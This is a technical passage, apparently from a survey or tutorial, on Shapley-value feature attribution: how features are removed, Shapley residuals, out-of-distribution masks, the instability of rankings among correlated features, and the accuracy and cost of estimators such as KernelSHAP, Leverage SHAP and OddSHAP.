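A model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, is a GAM, so it passes the test perfectly. But with conditional removal, its SHAP scores are $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ and $0.4x_2$. For an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the scores are −0.4 and +0.4, although the output is average and the model never uses the second feature. Marginal removal would give both features a score of zero for this input.

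Marginal removal has a different weakness because it can run the model on inputs that don't occur in the data. Suppose two features are always equal in the data and a network computes their product. A GAM that squares one of them reproduces every prediction in the dataset, so it also passes the test. But marginal SHAP also runs the network on inputs where the two features differ, and there the interaction matters. Günther and colleagues prove that if all the data lie on the diagonal where two features are equal, marginal SHAP scores are uninformative even for simple functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and have their average output fixed at zero.

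Even without correlation, equal accuracy is weaker evidence than equal predictions, because two models can make different mistakes at the same rate. Fitting the GAM to the black box's outputs instead of the original labels removes this ambiguity. A GAM can also fall short because it was trained badly, even if the task needs no interactions. The most informative result came from the tabular datasets, where the single-feature GAM failed but a GAM with a few interactions succeeded. Correlation is also a problem for users who only want to rank features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

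### A warning attached to each score

The GAM test gives one result for a whole dataset. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) introduces a way to measure how much of a feature's behaviour at a single input its Shapley value leaves out.

The phrase "never fails" can show how Shapley residuals are calculated, using a model that outputs 0 for neither word, −1 for either word alone and +1 for both. To isolate the effect of "never", the method records the change in output when "never" is added and records 0 when "fails" is added. If "never" is added first, the total is $-1 + 0 = -1$. If "fails" is added first, the total is $0 + 2 = 2$. For an additive model, the two totals would be the same. The method then finds the set of changes closest to the recorded ones (by least squares) that gives the same total in either order. That total is the Shapley value, 0.5, and the differences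 between the recorded and fitted changes are the Shapley residual.

| Step | Recorded effect of "never" | Closest consistent change | Residual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add "never" to neither word | −1 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Add "fails" to "never" | 0 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Add "fails" to neither word | 0 | −0.75 | +0.75 |
| Add "never" to "fails" | +2 | +1.25 | +0.75 |

The size of the residual, the square root of its sum of squares, is 1.5. This is about 67 percent of the size of the recorded effects, which is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. A user who sees the score reported as "0.5, with a residual of 67 percent" has good reason not to treat the word as a separate positive influence.

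A feature's residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount in every context. Adding up residuals tests a group of features. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, all three Shapley values are 1, but only $x_1$ has a zero residual. The residuals of $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to zero, which shows that these two features interact only with each other.

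Kumar and colleagues applied the measure to a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. For one input, the tree's average prediction was 0.24. Fixing the light level at 320 raised it to 0.40, fixing the hour at 10 raised it to 0.25, and fixing both lowered it to 0.01. The light level adds 0.16 when the hour is unknown and subtracts 0.24 when the hour is known. These effects average to a Shapley value of −0.04, which looks negligible, but the residual is large. Interpreting scores close to zero as no effect, as in the clinical-trial study, risks missing effects like these.

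The meaning of a residual depends on how the features are removed. With marginal removal, a non-zero residual indicates an interaction in the model, but with conditional removal, correlation in the data alone can produce one. For the additive model $x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 1), with standard normal features and correlation $\alpha$, the conditional scores are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$, and both residuals have size $2\alpha$. As the correlation approaches 1, both scores approach 2, even though $x_2$ has three times the weight of $x_1$. A non-zero residual is a reason for caution about such a score, but users cannot tell from its size alone whether the model or the data is responsible.

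The main obstacle is that computing an exact residual requires the model's output for every subset of features, which limits the method to about 20 to 30 features. Kumar and colleagues leave faster approximations to future work. For longer inputs, comparing insertion scores with leave-one-out scores is still feasible, but this check misses interactions that cancel out.

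## Which inputs are tested when features are removed, and what is missed when there are many?

Leave-one-out runs the model only on inputs that differ from the original in one feature. These inputs tend to be fairly realistic, but they don't test combinations of changes. Shapley and Banzhaf values do test combinations because they remove many features at once, but many of the resulting inputs are unlike anything in the model's training data. Both problems get worse as the number of features grows.

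### One change at a time

Scientists and engineers know the first problem from sensitivity analysis, which they use to find out which uncertain inputs of a simulation most affect its output. The most popular method starts with a best guess for every input and changes one input at a time while the others stay fixed. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument against it.

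Suppose each of $d$ inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, and the best guess for each is 1/2. The possible inputs then fill a cube with sides of length 1. Moving one input to its minimum or maximum leads from the centre of the cube to the centre of a face, a distance of 1/2. All the tested points therefore lie in a ball of radius 1/2 that just fits inside the cube. The ball's share of the cube's volume is

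$$\frac{\pi^{d/2}}{2^d\,\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Leave-one-out has a similar problem. Each feature has only two settings, kept and removed, and the method tests $d + 1$ of the $2^d$ combinations.

| Inputs $d$ | Ball's share of the cube | Leave-one-out's share of all masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 79% | 75% |
| 3 | 52% | 50% |
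| 10 | 0.25% | 1.1% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% | 0.002% |

The ball's share shrinks because most of a high-dimensional cube is far from its centre. With 12 inputs, a typical random point is about 1 unit from the centre, twice the ball's radius. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025), a paper on a battery model, calls the figure for 10 inputs "a very generous upper bound", because the tested points lie only on a cross inside the ball.

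One-at-a-time tests cover little of the input space, and they miss interactions because they never move more than one input away from the best guess. Some functions, such as the product of two inputs' distances from the best guess, are zero unless at least two inputs differ from it. Adding any multiple of such a function to the model leaves every tested output unchanged. The tests therefore can't show that a model is additive, and their results describe the whole model only if it is.

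The error can be small even when the tests cover little of the volume. If the model is additive, varying each input alone over its full range determines the entire function, even though the tested lines have no volume. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, make a similar exception for models known to be linear. If features are either kept or removed and only pairs interact, the outputs for 56 of the 1,024 masks for ten features determine the outputs for the other 968. How much testing is needed depends on the order of the interactions. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (2015) discusses a measure of this called the effective dimension, the smallest order such that terms up to that order account for nearly all of a function's variance. A function of 1,000 inputs can have an effective dimension of 2.

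The volume also does not reflect where the data are. When inputs are strongly correlated, real cases occupy a small part of the cube, and many of the untested corners represent cases that never occur.

Saltelli and colleagues recommend changing several inputs at once. They say modellers resist this because a single change is easy to interpret, because modellers trust the region around their best guess, and because simulations crash more often when many inputs change. They count the crashes as an advantage, since crashes expose errors in the code. A neural network usually doesn't crash when given an impossible input. It returns a number, and the attribution method includes that number in its average.

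### Inputs that could not occur

*Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 20-year-old bank client with 25 years of work experience, which marginal removal can create by mixing two records.

Such mismatches can be common. Suppose two features are normally distributed with equal spread and a correlation of 0.99. Call a pair of values suspicious if they are further apart than in 99.7 percent of real records. If one value comes from a different record, the pair is suspicious 76 percent of the time. Suppose a table has ten such pairs, all independent of each other. Leave-one-out always splits one pair, so 24 percent of its altered records have no suspicious pair. Random masks that keep each feature with probability 1/2 split five pairs on average, and fewer than 1 percent of the altered records have no suspicious pair.

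The removal method then determines the scores. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a dataset that records the same quantity in two units, so that $x_1 = 2x_2$ in every record. They compare the models $10x_1 + x_2$ (A) and $x_1 + 19x_2$ (B). We add a third model, $10x_1 + x_2 - 10x_1(x_1 - 2x_2)$ (C), to show how baseline and marginal removal can differ. All three return $21x_2$ for every record that can occur. The table gives the Shapley scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the record (2, 1), where the output is 21, assuming that $x_2$ has mean 0 and variance 1.

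| Removal | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline of zeros | 20 and 1 | 2 and 19 | 0 and 21 |
| Marginal | 20 and 1 | 2 and 19 | 20 and 1 |
| Conditional | 10.5 and 10.5 | 10.5 and 10.5 | 10.5 and 10.5 |

For model C, baseline removal tests the model on the record (2, 0), which can't occur, and the model returns −20. The extra term in C affects only such impossible records, but it lowers the baseline score of $x_1$ from 20 to 0. A developer could use a term like this to hide the model's reliance on a feature. Zhao and colleagues point out that published attacks on explanation methods exploit this weakness.

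Conditional removal runs the models only on possible records and gives them all the same scores. But, as in the earlier examples with correlated features, $x_1$ would also get 10.5 if the model were $21x_2$, which doesn't use $x_1$. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) repeats the common distinction that marginal scores are "true to the model" and conditional scores are "true to the data". A lender who must tell a rejected applicant which factors its model used needs marginal scores. A medical researcher who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease may prefer conditional scores.

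The same paper shows that scores from the original version of TreeSHAP, a popular, fast algorithm for models built from decision trees, do not converge to the marginal or the conditional scores, even with very large datasets. This version fills in missing features using the proportions of training records in each branch. It can also rank the features differently for two trees that compute the same function.

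### Estimating conditional averages

Conditional removal requires the average output over records that share the kept values, and few records match when many features are kept. In 10,000 records of independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", the expected number of matches is about 312 for five kept features, about 10 for ten, and 0.01 for twenty. A typical random mask on a 100-feature input keeps about 50. Correlation between features makes some combinations of values common, so more records match them, but precise measurements reduce the number of matches because records rarely share exact values.

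If every value in a table is unique, the only record that matches the kept values is the one being explained. Every mask that keeps at least one feature then returns the full output, as in the OR function, and all $d$ features get the same Shapley score no matter what the model does. Zhao and colleagues give a milder example with 100 records and the model $10x_2$. Only one record has $x_1 = 5$, and its $x_2$ is 1, so the estimated average output for $x_1 = 5$ is 10, while the true average is 0. This gives $x_1$ a score of 5, although the model ignores $x_1$ and the two features are unrelated.

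The alternative is to make assumptions, for example that the features are independent or that a smooth curve describes how they depend on each other. Zhao and colleagues divide the error accordingly. Let $\hat f_N$ be the estimate of $f$ from $N$ records, and let $\hat f$ be what the same procedure would give with unlimited records. Then

$$\phi(\hat f_N) - \phi(f) = \underbrace{\phi(\hat f_N) - \phi(\hat f)}_{\text{observation bias}} + \underbrace{\phi(\hat f) - \phi(f)}_{\text{structural bias}}$$

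Here $f$ uses the true conditional averages. Observation bias comes from having too little data, and structural bias comes from wrong assumptions. Both can remain even if the computer evaluates all $2^d$ masks, so they are separate from estimation error. Reducing one usually increases the other. A fixed baseline has no observation bias because it needs no data, but it can have a large structural bias. Exact matching removes structural bias, but its observation bias can be severe.

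Zhao and colleagues tested this on two datasets, one of hourly bike rentals and one of census records used to predict income. They trained a classifier to tell real records from records with random replacements. They counted an altered record as unrealistic if the classifier gave it less than a 30 percent chance of being real.

| Replacement values | Unrealistic, bike rentals | Unrealistic, census |
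| --- | --- | --- |
| Drawn evenly from each feature's range | 87% | 90% |
| Drawn from the data, each feature separately | 76% | 69% |
| Fixed baseline | 67% | 76% |
| Marginal (drawn together from one record) | 54% | 45% |

The rates depend on the classifier and the threshold, so comparing methods is more informative than any single rate. A high rate also does not show how inaccurate the scores are, because a model may behave sensibly on unrealistic records.

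Zhao and colleagues looked for structural bias by comparing features that carry nearly the same information. Temperature and "feels-like" temperature have a correlation of 0.99 in the bike data, yet TreeSHAP and all four methods in the table gave temperature a much higher score. In the census data, these methods gave all the credit to weekly working hours and none to the same quantity in minutes. A surrogate model, trained to predict the original model's output from incomplete records, divided the credit more evenly. Zhao and colleagues treat unequal scores as errors because they want scores that are true to the data. But if the model never uses the minutes column, zero is the correct score for someone who wants to know how the model works.

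The surrogate had the opposite weakness. Scores from the marginal method stabilized at about 1,000 records, but on the census data the surrogate's scores still had a noticeably higher observation bias at 10,000. When Zhao and colleagues added a pure-noise column with unusually high values in 1 of every 1,000 records, the surrogate gave the noise high importance in exactly those records. Both datasets have fewer than 20 features. Zhao and colleagues expect the surrogate to do worse with more features but did not test this.

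*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) replaces custom-built estimators with general-purpose models for tabular data. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) derives confidence intervals; existing software for conditional scores offered none with guaranteed coverage. These intervals apply to a feature's importance across a whole dataset, so they do not measure the uncertainty of scores for a single prediction. The first paper calls conditional Shapley values standard, but the second notes that recent releases of widely used software default to marginal removal.

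### Rankings that change with retraining

Correlated features cause a further problem even when the scores for a given model are exact. If two features carry the same information, one training run may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows why no single ranking can accommodate this. It concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, such as its average absolute SHAP score across a dataset, and defines three properties of a ranking:

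- *Faithful*: if feature $j$ is more important than feature $k$ in the model, the ranking puts $j$ above $k$.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for every model that the training procedure can produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients scores.)

The proof assumes that, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, some training run produces a model in which $j$ is more important, and another produces a model in which $k$ is more important. A complete ranking must place one above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is stable, it keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the second, where $k$ is more important.

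The proof uses correlation only to support the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of two features' importance. It therefore also covers uncorrelated features of similar importance if their order can flip, and it does not apply to correlated features if training always produces the same model. The practical importance of the result depends on how often rankings actually flip.

In the paper's survey, 68 percent of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings. Its description of ranking a correlated pair as "a coin flip" is an upper limit that applies when the two features are interchangeable. In its simulation with two groups of five correlated features, two training runs ordered a pair differently 16 to 19 percent of the time, and this rate barely changed as the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

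How importance is divided among correlated features also depends on the type of model. The lasso, a form of linear regression that drops unneeded features, tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and give the others zero. Random forests divide the importance more evenly as the number of trees grows. For gradient boosting, where each new tree corrects the errors of the previous ones, the theory predicts that the favoured feature is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as important as the others, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ this ratio is 5.3. In the simulations, where importance was measured by how often trees split on each feature, the ratio was 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep.

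The paper proposes giving up a complete ranking of features. Its method, DASH, trains several models with different random seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the difference in importance between two features is too small compared with its variation across models. The resulting partial ordering might place income and debt level above age without ranking income against debt level. In the simulation, averaging over 25 models reduced disagreements to between 3 and 4 percent.

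Reliably ranking two features of similar importance can take many models. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in importance and $\sigma$ its standard deviation across training runs. According to the paper's formula, it takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models to reduce the chance of the wrong order to 5 percent. This is about 120 models for two closely related tumour measurements in a breast cancer dataset. The number grows without limit as $\Delta$ approaches zero, so the only practical option for nearly interchangeable features is to rank them as tied.

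The average describes what models of this kind tend to learn, and it can be wrong about the one in use. A rejected loan applicant, for example, needs to know what the lender's model did. For such questions, the paper recommends reporting the single model's scores with a warning that they are unstable. Conditional removal gives exact copies of a feature the same score in every model, but the paper argues that the conflict persists for correlated features with equal causal effects.

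### Training the model on masked inputs

Another approach is to train the model on masked inputs, so that they are no longer unlike its training data. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) trains a network to select a small set of features and to return the same prediction when everything else is masked. The masked features can be replaced with fixed baseline values, values drawn from a conditional distribution, or values chosen to change the prediction if possible. This method produces one sufficient set of features for each input instead of a score for every feature, and the network learns to handle only the masks it selects.

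*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses masking throughout the training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model. The model learns to restore text in which a mask marker has replaced a random share of the tokens (words or parts of words), from none to all. If training draws this share evenly, every number of masked tokens is equally common, just as Shapley values give every subset size the same total weight.

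This kind of training also gives "removed" a clear meaning. A model that predicts masked text well has learned what to expect on average given the visible tokens, which is what conditional removal tries to estimate. Unlike a surrogate, it is also the model that users want explained. The conflict between being true to the model and true to the data largely disappears, because when the input contains the same information twice, a model trained this way uses one copy if the other is missing.

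Masking seems to reduce the model's ability moderately. Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. This comparison does not isolate the effect of masking, because Steerling-8B also has a layer that expresses its predictions through human-readable concepts. The benchmarks also do not measure how accurate the model's attributions are.

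Madsen and colleagues distinguish between two requirements for a faithful explanation. *Validity* means the model's training prepared it for the altered inputs, and *agreement* means the scores correctly predict the effect of a change. Training on masked inputs provides validity but does not make the effects of tokens additive. Steerling-8B's input scores are leave-one-out scores, and the sum of two tokens' scores can still misstate the effect of removing both. If a model trained on masks returned the same outputs for "never fails" as in the earlier example, those outputs would be more trustworthy, but the interaction would still be 3.

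## How many model evaluations do accurate scores need as the number of features grows?

Training on masked inputs can make the outputs $f(S)$ more trustworthy, but computing scores from them still requires running the model many times. The number of runs needed depends on estimation error, so this section measures accuracy against the exact score, even when the additive explanation built from that score predicts poorly.

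Leave-one-out scores take $d + 1$ evaluations. Exact Shapley values of an arbitrary model take all $2^d$, because every output has a non-zero weight in the formula, so the scores can't be determined if any output is unknown. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) calculated exact Shapley values for 14 factors in a climate model, which took 16,384 evaluations, and each additional factor would double that number.

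Any one output has very little effect on a feature's score, though. With 100 features, the output for a given subset of 50 has a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-31}$. A sample of outputs can therefore give a good estimate, as long as the outputs left out are similar to those included.

### Models that allow a shortcut

The figure of $2^d$ evaluations applies when the model is treated as a black box. Fumagalli and colleagues' paper on the odd part of a function lists model families with fast exact algorithms: decision trees, linear models, graph neural networks, Gaussian processes and nearest-neighbour models (where the scores are for training examples instead of features).

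Tree models allow such a shortcut because their output is a sum over leaves, and each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. In a tree four levels deep, that is at most four features, even if the table has 100 columns. With baseline or marginal removal, an algorithm can solve a small Shapley problem for each leaf and add up the results.

Exact scores can be hard to compute even when the model has an additive structure inside. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses SHAP scores for GAMs with independent features. If the model returns the sum of its curves and each feature has a small fixed set of possible values, exact scores take polynomial time. If the model returns only a yes/no decision, made by comparing the sum with a threshold, the problem is #P-complete, among the hardest counting problems. The threshold creates interactions between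 features that were absent from the sum, as in a majority vote. Explaining the sum instead of the decision avoids this difficulty. The paper also gives a fast method for decisions when the model's weights have low precision and each feature again has a small set of values.

### Sampling orders of arrival

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values for a black-box model directly from their definition. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time and records each change in output, then averages each feature's changes over $M$ such orders. Each order takes $d - 1$ new evaluations, since all orders share the empty and the full input.

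If a feature's changes always lie within an interval of width $r$, the climate paper bounds the chance that its estimated score is off by $\varepsilon$ or more by $2\exp(-2M\varepsilon^2/r^2)$. To keep all $d$ scores within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M \ge \frac{r^2}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2d}{\delta}$$

orders. The number of orders grows only with the logarithm of $d$, so the number of evaluations grows roughly as $d \log d$. With $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound asks for about 164,000 evaluations at 100 features and 2.1 million at 1,000. At 10 features it asks for 10,800, ten times as many as the exact calculation.

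However, a fixed error of 0.05 is a weaker result when there are more features. If 100 features share a total effect of 1, the average score is 0.01, and an error of 0.05 is five times that. The AND function, for example, returns 1 only if every feature is present. In each order, the last feature to arrive gets 1 and the others get 0, so with $M$ orders the standard error of a score, relative to its true value of $1/d$, is $\sqrt{(d-1)/M}$. Reducing this to 10 percent takes $100(d-1)^2$ evaluations, or about 980,000 at 100 features, so the number of evaluations now grows with the square of $d$. For an additive function, one order gives exact scores at any $d$, because a feature's change is the same in every order.

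Running each order backwards as well can make the scores much more accurate. When two features interact, the whole interaction is credited to whichever is added second. Averaging an order with its reverse gives each feature half, which is its Shapley share. If a model has no interactions beyond pairs, a single order and its reverse therefore give exact Shapley values for all features in $2d$ evaluations. With 100 features, that is 200 evaluations, although the function has 5,051 unknown coefficients.

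The climate paper points out that reversal does not always reduce the variance by much. For the AND of 100 features, it lowers the variance by only 1 percent, because a feature is rarely last in either direction.

### KernelSHAP

Permutation sampling uses each output for at most two scores per order. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, uses every output for all $d$ scores. It relies on the fact that Shapley values minimise a weighted squared error,

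$$L(\phi) = \sum_{0 < |S| < d} w(|S|) \Big( f(S) - f(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Big)^2, \qquad w(s) = \frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\,(d-s)}$$

among all scores that add up to $f(D) - f(\varnothing)$. KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to these weights and solves the same least-squares problem on the sample. All subsets of size $s$ together have a weight of $1/(s(d-s))$, so very small and very large subsets dominate. With 100 features, about 20 percent of the draws keep exactly 1 or 99 features, and 0.4 percent keep 50.

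It is hard to prove that KernelSHAP is unbiased, so Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, built a version that provably is. They compared the two over 250 runs on one prediction from a census income model and recommend the original, which had almost no bias and a much lower variance. One likely reason for the lower variance is that the original's estimates are exact for an additive model once the sampled subsets determine the scores, while the unbiased version's still have sampling noise. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note this exactness in *Shapley Values*, and reaching it can take as few as about $d$ evaluations. The unbiased version's variance falls in proportion to $1/m$, so halving its typical error takes four times as many evaluations. Covert and Lee use the same rate as a working hypothesis for the original.

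### What the leverage-score guarantee covers

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced them with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much a regression depends on each row of its data. They proved that the leverage score of a subset $S$ is $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$, so their method can pick a size from 1 to $d-1$ uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size. With 100 features, subsets of size 1 or 99 make up 2 percent of the draws instead of 20, and the regression reweights the sample so that it still estimates the Shapley values.

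Their method, Leverage SHAP, has the following guarantee. With a number of evaluations on the order of

$$d \log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy $L(\tilde\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(\phi)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\phi$ are the exact Shapley values. For a fixed failure probability, this is the "$d \log d$ plus $d/\varepsilon$" that makes the cost look almost linear in the number of features.

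The guarantee bounds the regression loss, not the error in the scores. It ensures that the estimates fit the model's outputs nearly as well as the exact Shapley values do. If the exact values fit badly, $L(\phi)$ is large, and estimates that satisfy the guarantee can still be far from the exact values.

### Interactions as noise

The noise in this regression comes from interactions between features. Because of them, an additive fit misses each output by some amount, and the random sample of masked inputs determines which of these errors enter the regression. The model itself adds no noise, since it always gives the same output for the same masked input.

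"Never fails" is the smallest example of this effect. Its two scores must add up to 1, and the exact scores are 0.5 each. If the sample contains only the mask that keeps "never", where the output is −1, the regression returns −1 for "never" and +2 for "fails". If it contains only the mask that keeps "fails", the regression returns +2 for "never" and −1 for "fails". The model's output is recorded correctly in both samples, and the error comes entirely from the interaction between the two words.

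The size of this effect follows from a property of the regression that Musco and Witter derive. For any scores with the right total,

$$\sum_i (\tilde\phi_i - \phi_i)^2 = d\,\big[L(\tilde\phi) - L(\phi)\big] \le d\,\varepsilon\,L(\phi)$$

where the inequality is the guarantee. In the two-word example, the exact scores have a loss of 2.25 and the estimates have a loss of 4.5. Twice the difference is 4.5, which matches the squared errors of 1.5 in each score.

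Additive error therefore increases the number of evaluations needed to remove estimation error. When the model is additive, $L(\phi)$ is zero and the $d/\varepsilon$ term is irrelevant. For the AND function, $L(\phi)$ is about $(\ln d - 0.42)/d$, while the squared scores add up to $1/d$. To guarantee a total squared error of 1 percent of that sum at 100 features, $\varepsilon$ has to be about 0.000024, which makes $d/\varepsilon$ about 4.2 million. For this function, the number of evaluations in the guarantee grows almost linearly in $d$ at fixed $\varepsilon$, but as $d^2 \log d$ at fixed relative accuracy. These upper bounds omit their constants, so they show how the guarantee scales but not how many evaluations a user will need.

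Musco and Witter express the same dependence using a ratio $\gamma$, which measures the loss of the exact scores relative to what those scores explain. In their experiments, every regression-based estimator became less accurate as $\gamma$ increased.

The practical results are far better than the worst case. They tested eight datasets with models made of 100 trees, for which the exact scores are available. On a crime dataset with 101 features, ten evaluations per feature gave these errors, measured as squared error relative to the squared size of the scores:

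| Method | Mean relative squared error |
| --- | --- |
| Basic KernelSHAP | 0.118 |
| Optimised KernelSHAP in the *shap* library | 0.023 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.014 |

An error of 0.014 means that the estimates differ from the exact scores by about 12 percent of the scores' overall size. Across all datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the squared error of the optimised version. Paired sampling, which both of the better methods use, made a larger difference, cutting the squared error by a factor of about four or more.

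### Why paired sampling works

Covert and Lee proposed paired sampling for KernelSHAP. Whenever the method draws a subset $S$, it also evaluates the complement, which contains all features outside $S$. In "never fails", if one mask keeps only "never", its complement keeps only "fails". The regression then uses both masks and returns 0.5 for each word. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact whenever no interaction involves more than two features.

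PolySHAP, which Fumagalli and colleagues published in January 2026, explains why pairing also helps with other models. It attacks the noise directly by adding terms for sets of features to the regression. Each term has a coefficient $\beta_T$ that counts only when all of $T$ is present. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each coefficient equally among the members of its set:

$$\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i,\; |T| \ge 2} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}$$

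The user still receives one number per feature, so the additive error stays the same. The extra terms only account for variation that would otherwise make the estimates less accurate. The estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the sample approaches all $2^d$ subsets, whichever terms the analyst includes. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, had proved this for a closely related method with interactions of up to three features.

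The PolySHAP paper proves that paired KernelSHAP returns exactly the same scores as a paired PolySHAP fit with a term for every pair of features, provided the sample is large enough to determine the PolySHAP fit. At 100 features, a regression with 100 unknowns then gives the same scores as one with 5,050.

Adding triples to the fit greatly increases the computation. One hundred features have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A fit that includes them all needs more evaluations than terms, so more than 166,750, and the regression matrix would take up about 220 gigabytes at standard precision. The time to solve the regression grows with the number of evaluations times the square of the number of terms. On 15 test problems, Fumagalli and colleagues found clear gains from triples on several of the smaller inputs. With 60 or more features, the budget of at most 20,000 evaluations allowed only a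 few triples, and the gains were modest.

The later paper on the odd part of a function gives a more general explanation. Parity terms of even order do not affect Shapley values, and Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired sampling splits the regression into separate problems for the odd and even parts. Even-order interactions of any size therefore no longer add noise, which leaves only parity interactions of odd order, such as those among three or five features, as a source of noise.

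Paired sampling can waste half of its evaluations. If a function is the sum of a constant and an odd part, and its outputs for the empty and full inputs are known, the output for $S$ determines the output for its complement, so evaluating the complement adds no information. Fumagalli and colleagues caution that paired sampling is not certain to beat unpaired sampling, although it did on every problem in their comparison.

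### OddSHAP and its benchmark

OddSHAP, the estimator from the same paper, combines pairing with a small selection of interactions. It has three steps:

1. Draw paired subsets and take half the difference between the two outputs in each pair, which isolates the odd part.
2. Train boosted trees to predict the output from the mask, and use a method called ProxySPEX to extract the largest odd-order parity coefficients from the trees.
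3. Fit a regression with all the single features and the selected interactions, and convert the result into Shapley values.

OddSHAP's regression has about one term for every ten evaluations. With 101 features and 11,126 evaluations, it can include about 1,000 interactions, out of 166,650 possible triples and far more sets of five or seven features. If there are fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the trees.

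Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight problems, using roughly 100 model evaluations per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for four of them. RegressionMSR trains boosted trees on the masks, then uses the trees' prediction errors to correct the scores from the trees.

| Problem | $d$ | Evaluations | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
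| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT (film reviews) | 14 | 1,440 | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $7.7 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Estate (table) | 15 | 1,722 | $5.3 \times 10^{-3}$ | $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| ViT16 (images) | 16 | 1,705 | $1.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
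| Cancer (table) | 30 | 2,281 | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| IL60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.7 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| CG60 (synthetic) | 60 | 5,521 | $1.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| NHANES (table) | 79 | 5,864 | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | $5.8 \times 10^{-5}$ |
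| Crime (table) | 101 | 11,126 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Values in the same row can be compared. OddSHAP had the best average rank, though RegressionMSR did slightly better on the two neural networks. On every problem, OddSHAP's squared error was at most a ninth of permutation sampling's.

Comparing errors down a column doesn't show how much harder estimation gets as the number of features grows. OddSHAP's error is about 80,000 times larger on the crime data, with 101 features, than on IL60, with 60, but the two problems differ in more than their number of features. Squared error depends on the units of the output, so multiplying a model's output by 1,000 multiplies the squared error by a million. The problems also differ in their models and in the strength of their interactions. The share of all masks that each method uses falls too, from 9 percent at 14 features to practically none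 at 101. Measuring how error grows with $d$ would take inputs of increasing length from the same kind of model, with the errors scaled to the size of the scores.

The accuracy of FFD-RD, another method in the benchmark, can depend heavily on the type of model. FFD-RD uses a fixed design whose number of evaluations grows with $d^2$, and it assumes that interactions of five or more features are exactly zero. On the cancer data, where the model consists of trees, its error was $6.4 \times 10^{-7}$, well below OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT, a language model, its error was $1.6 \times 10^{-3}$, higher than permutation sampling's. Fumagalli and colleagues checked the interactions and found that high-order interactions were negligible in the tree models but not in the neural networks.

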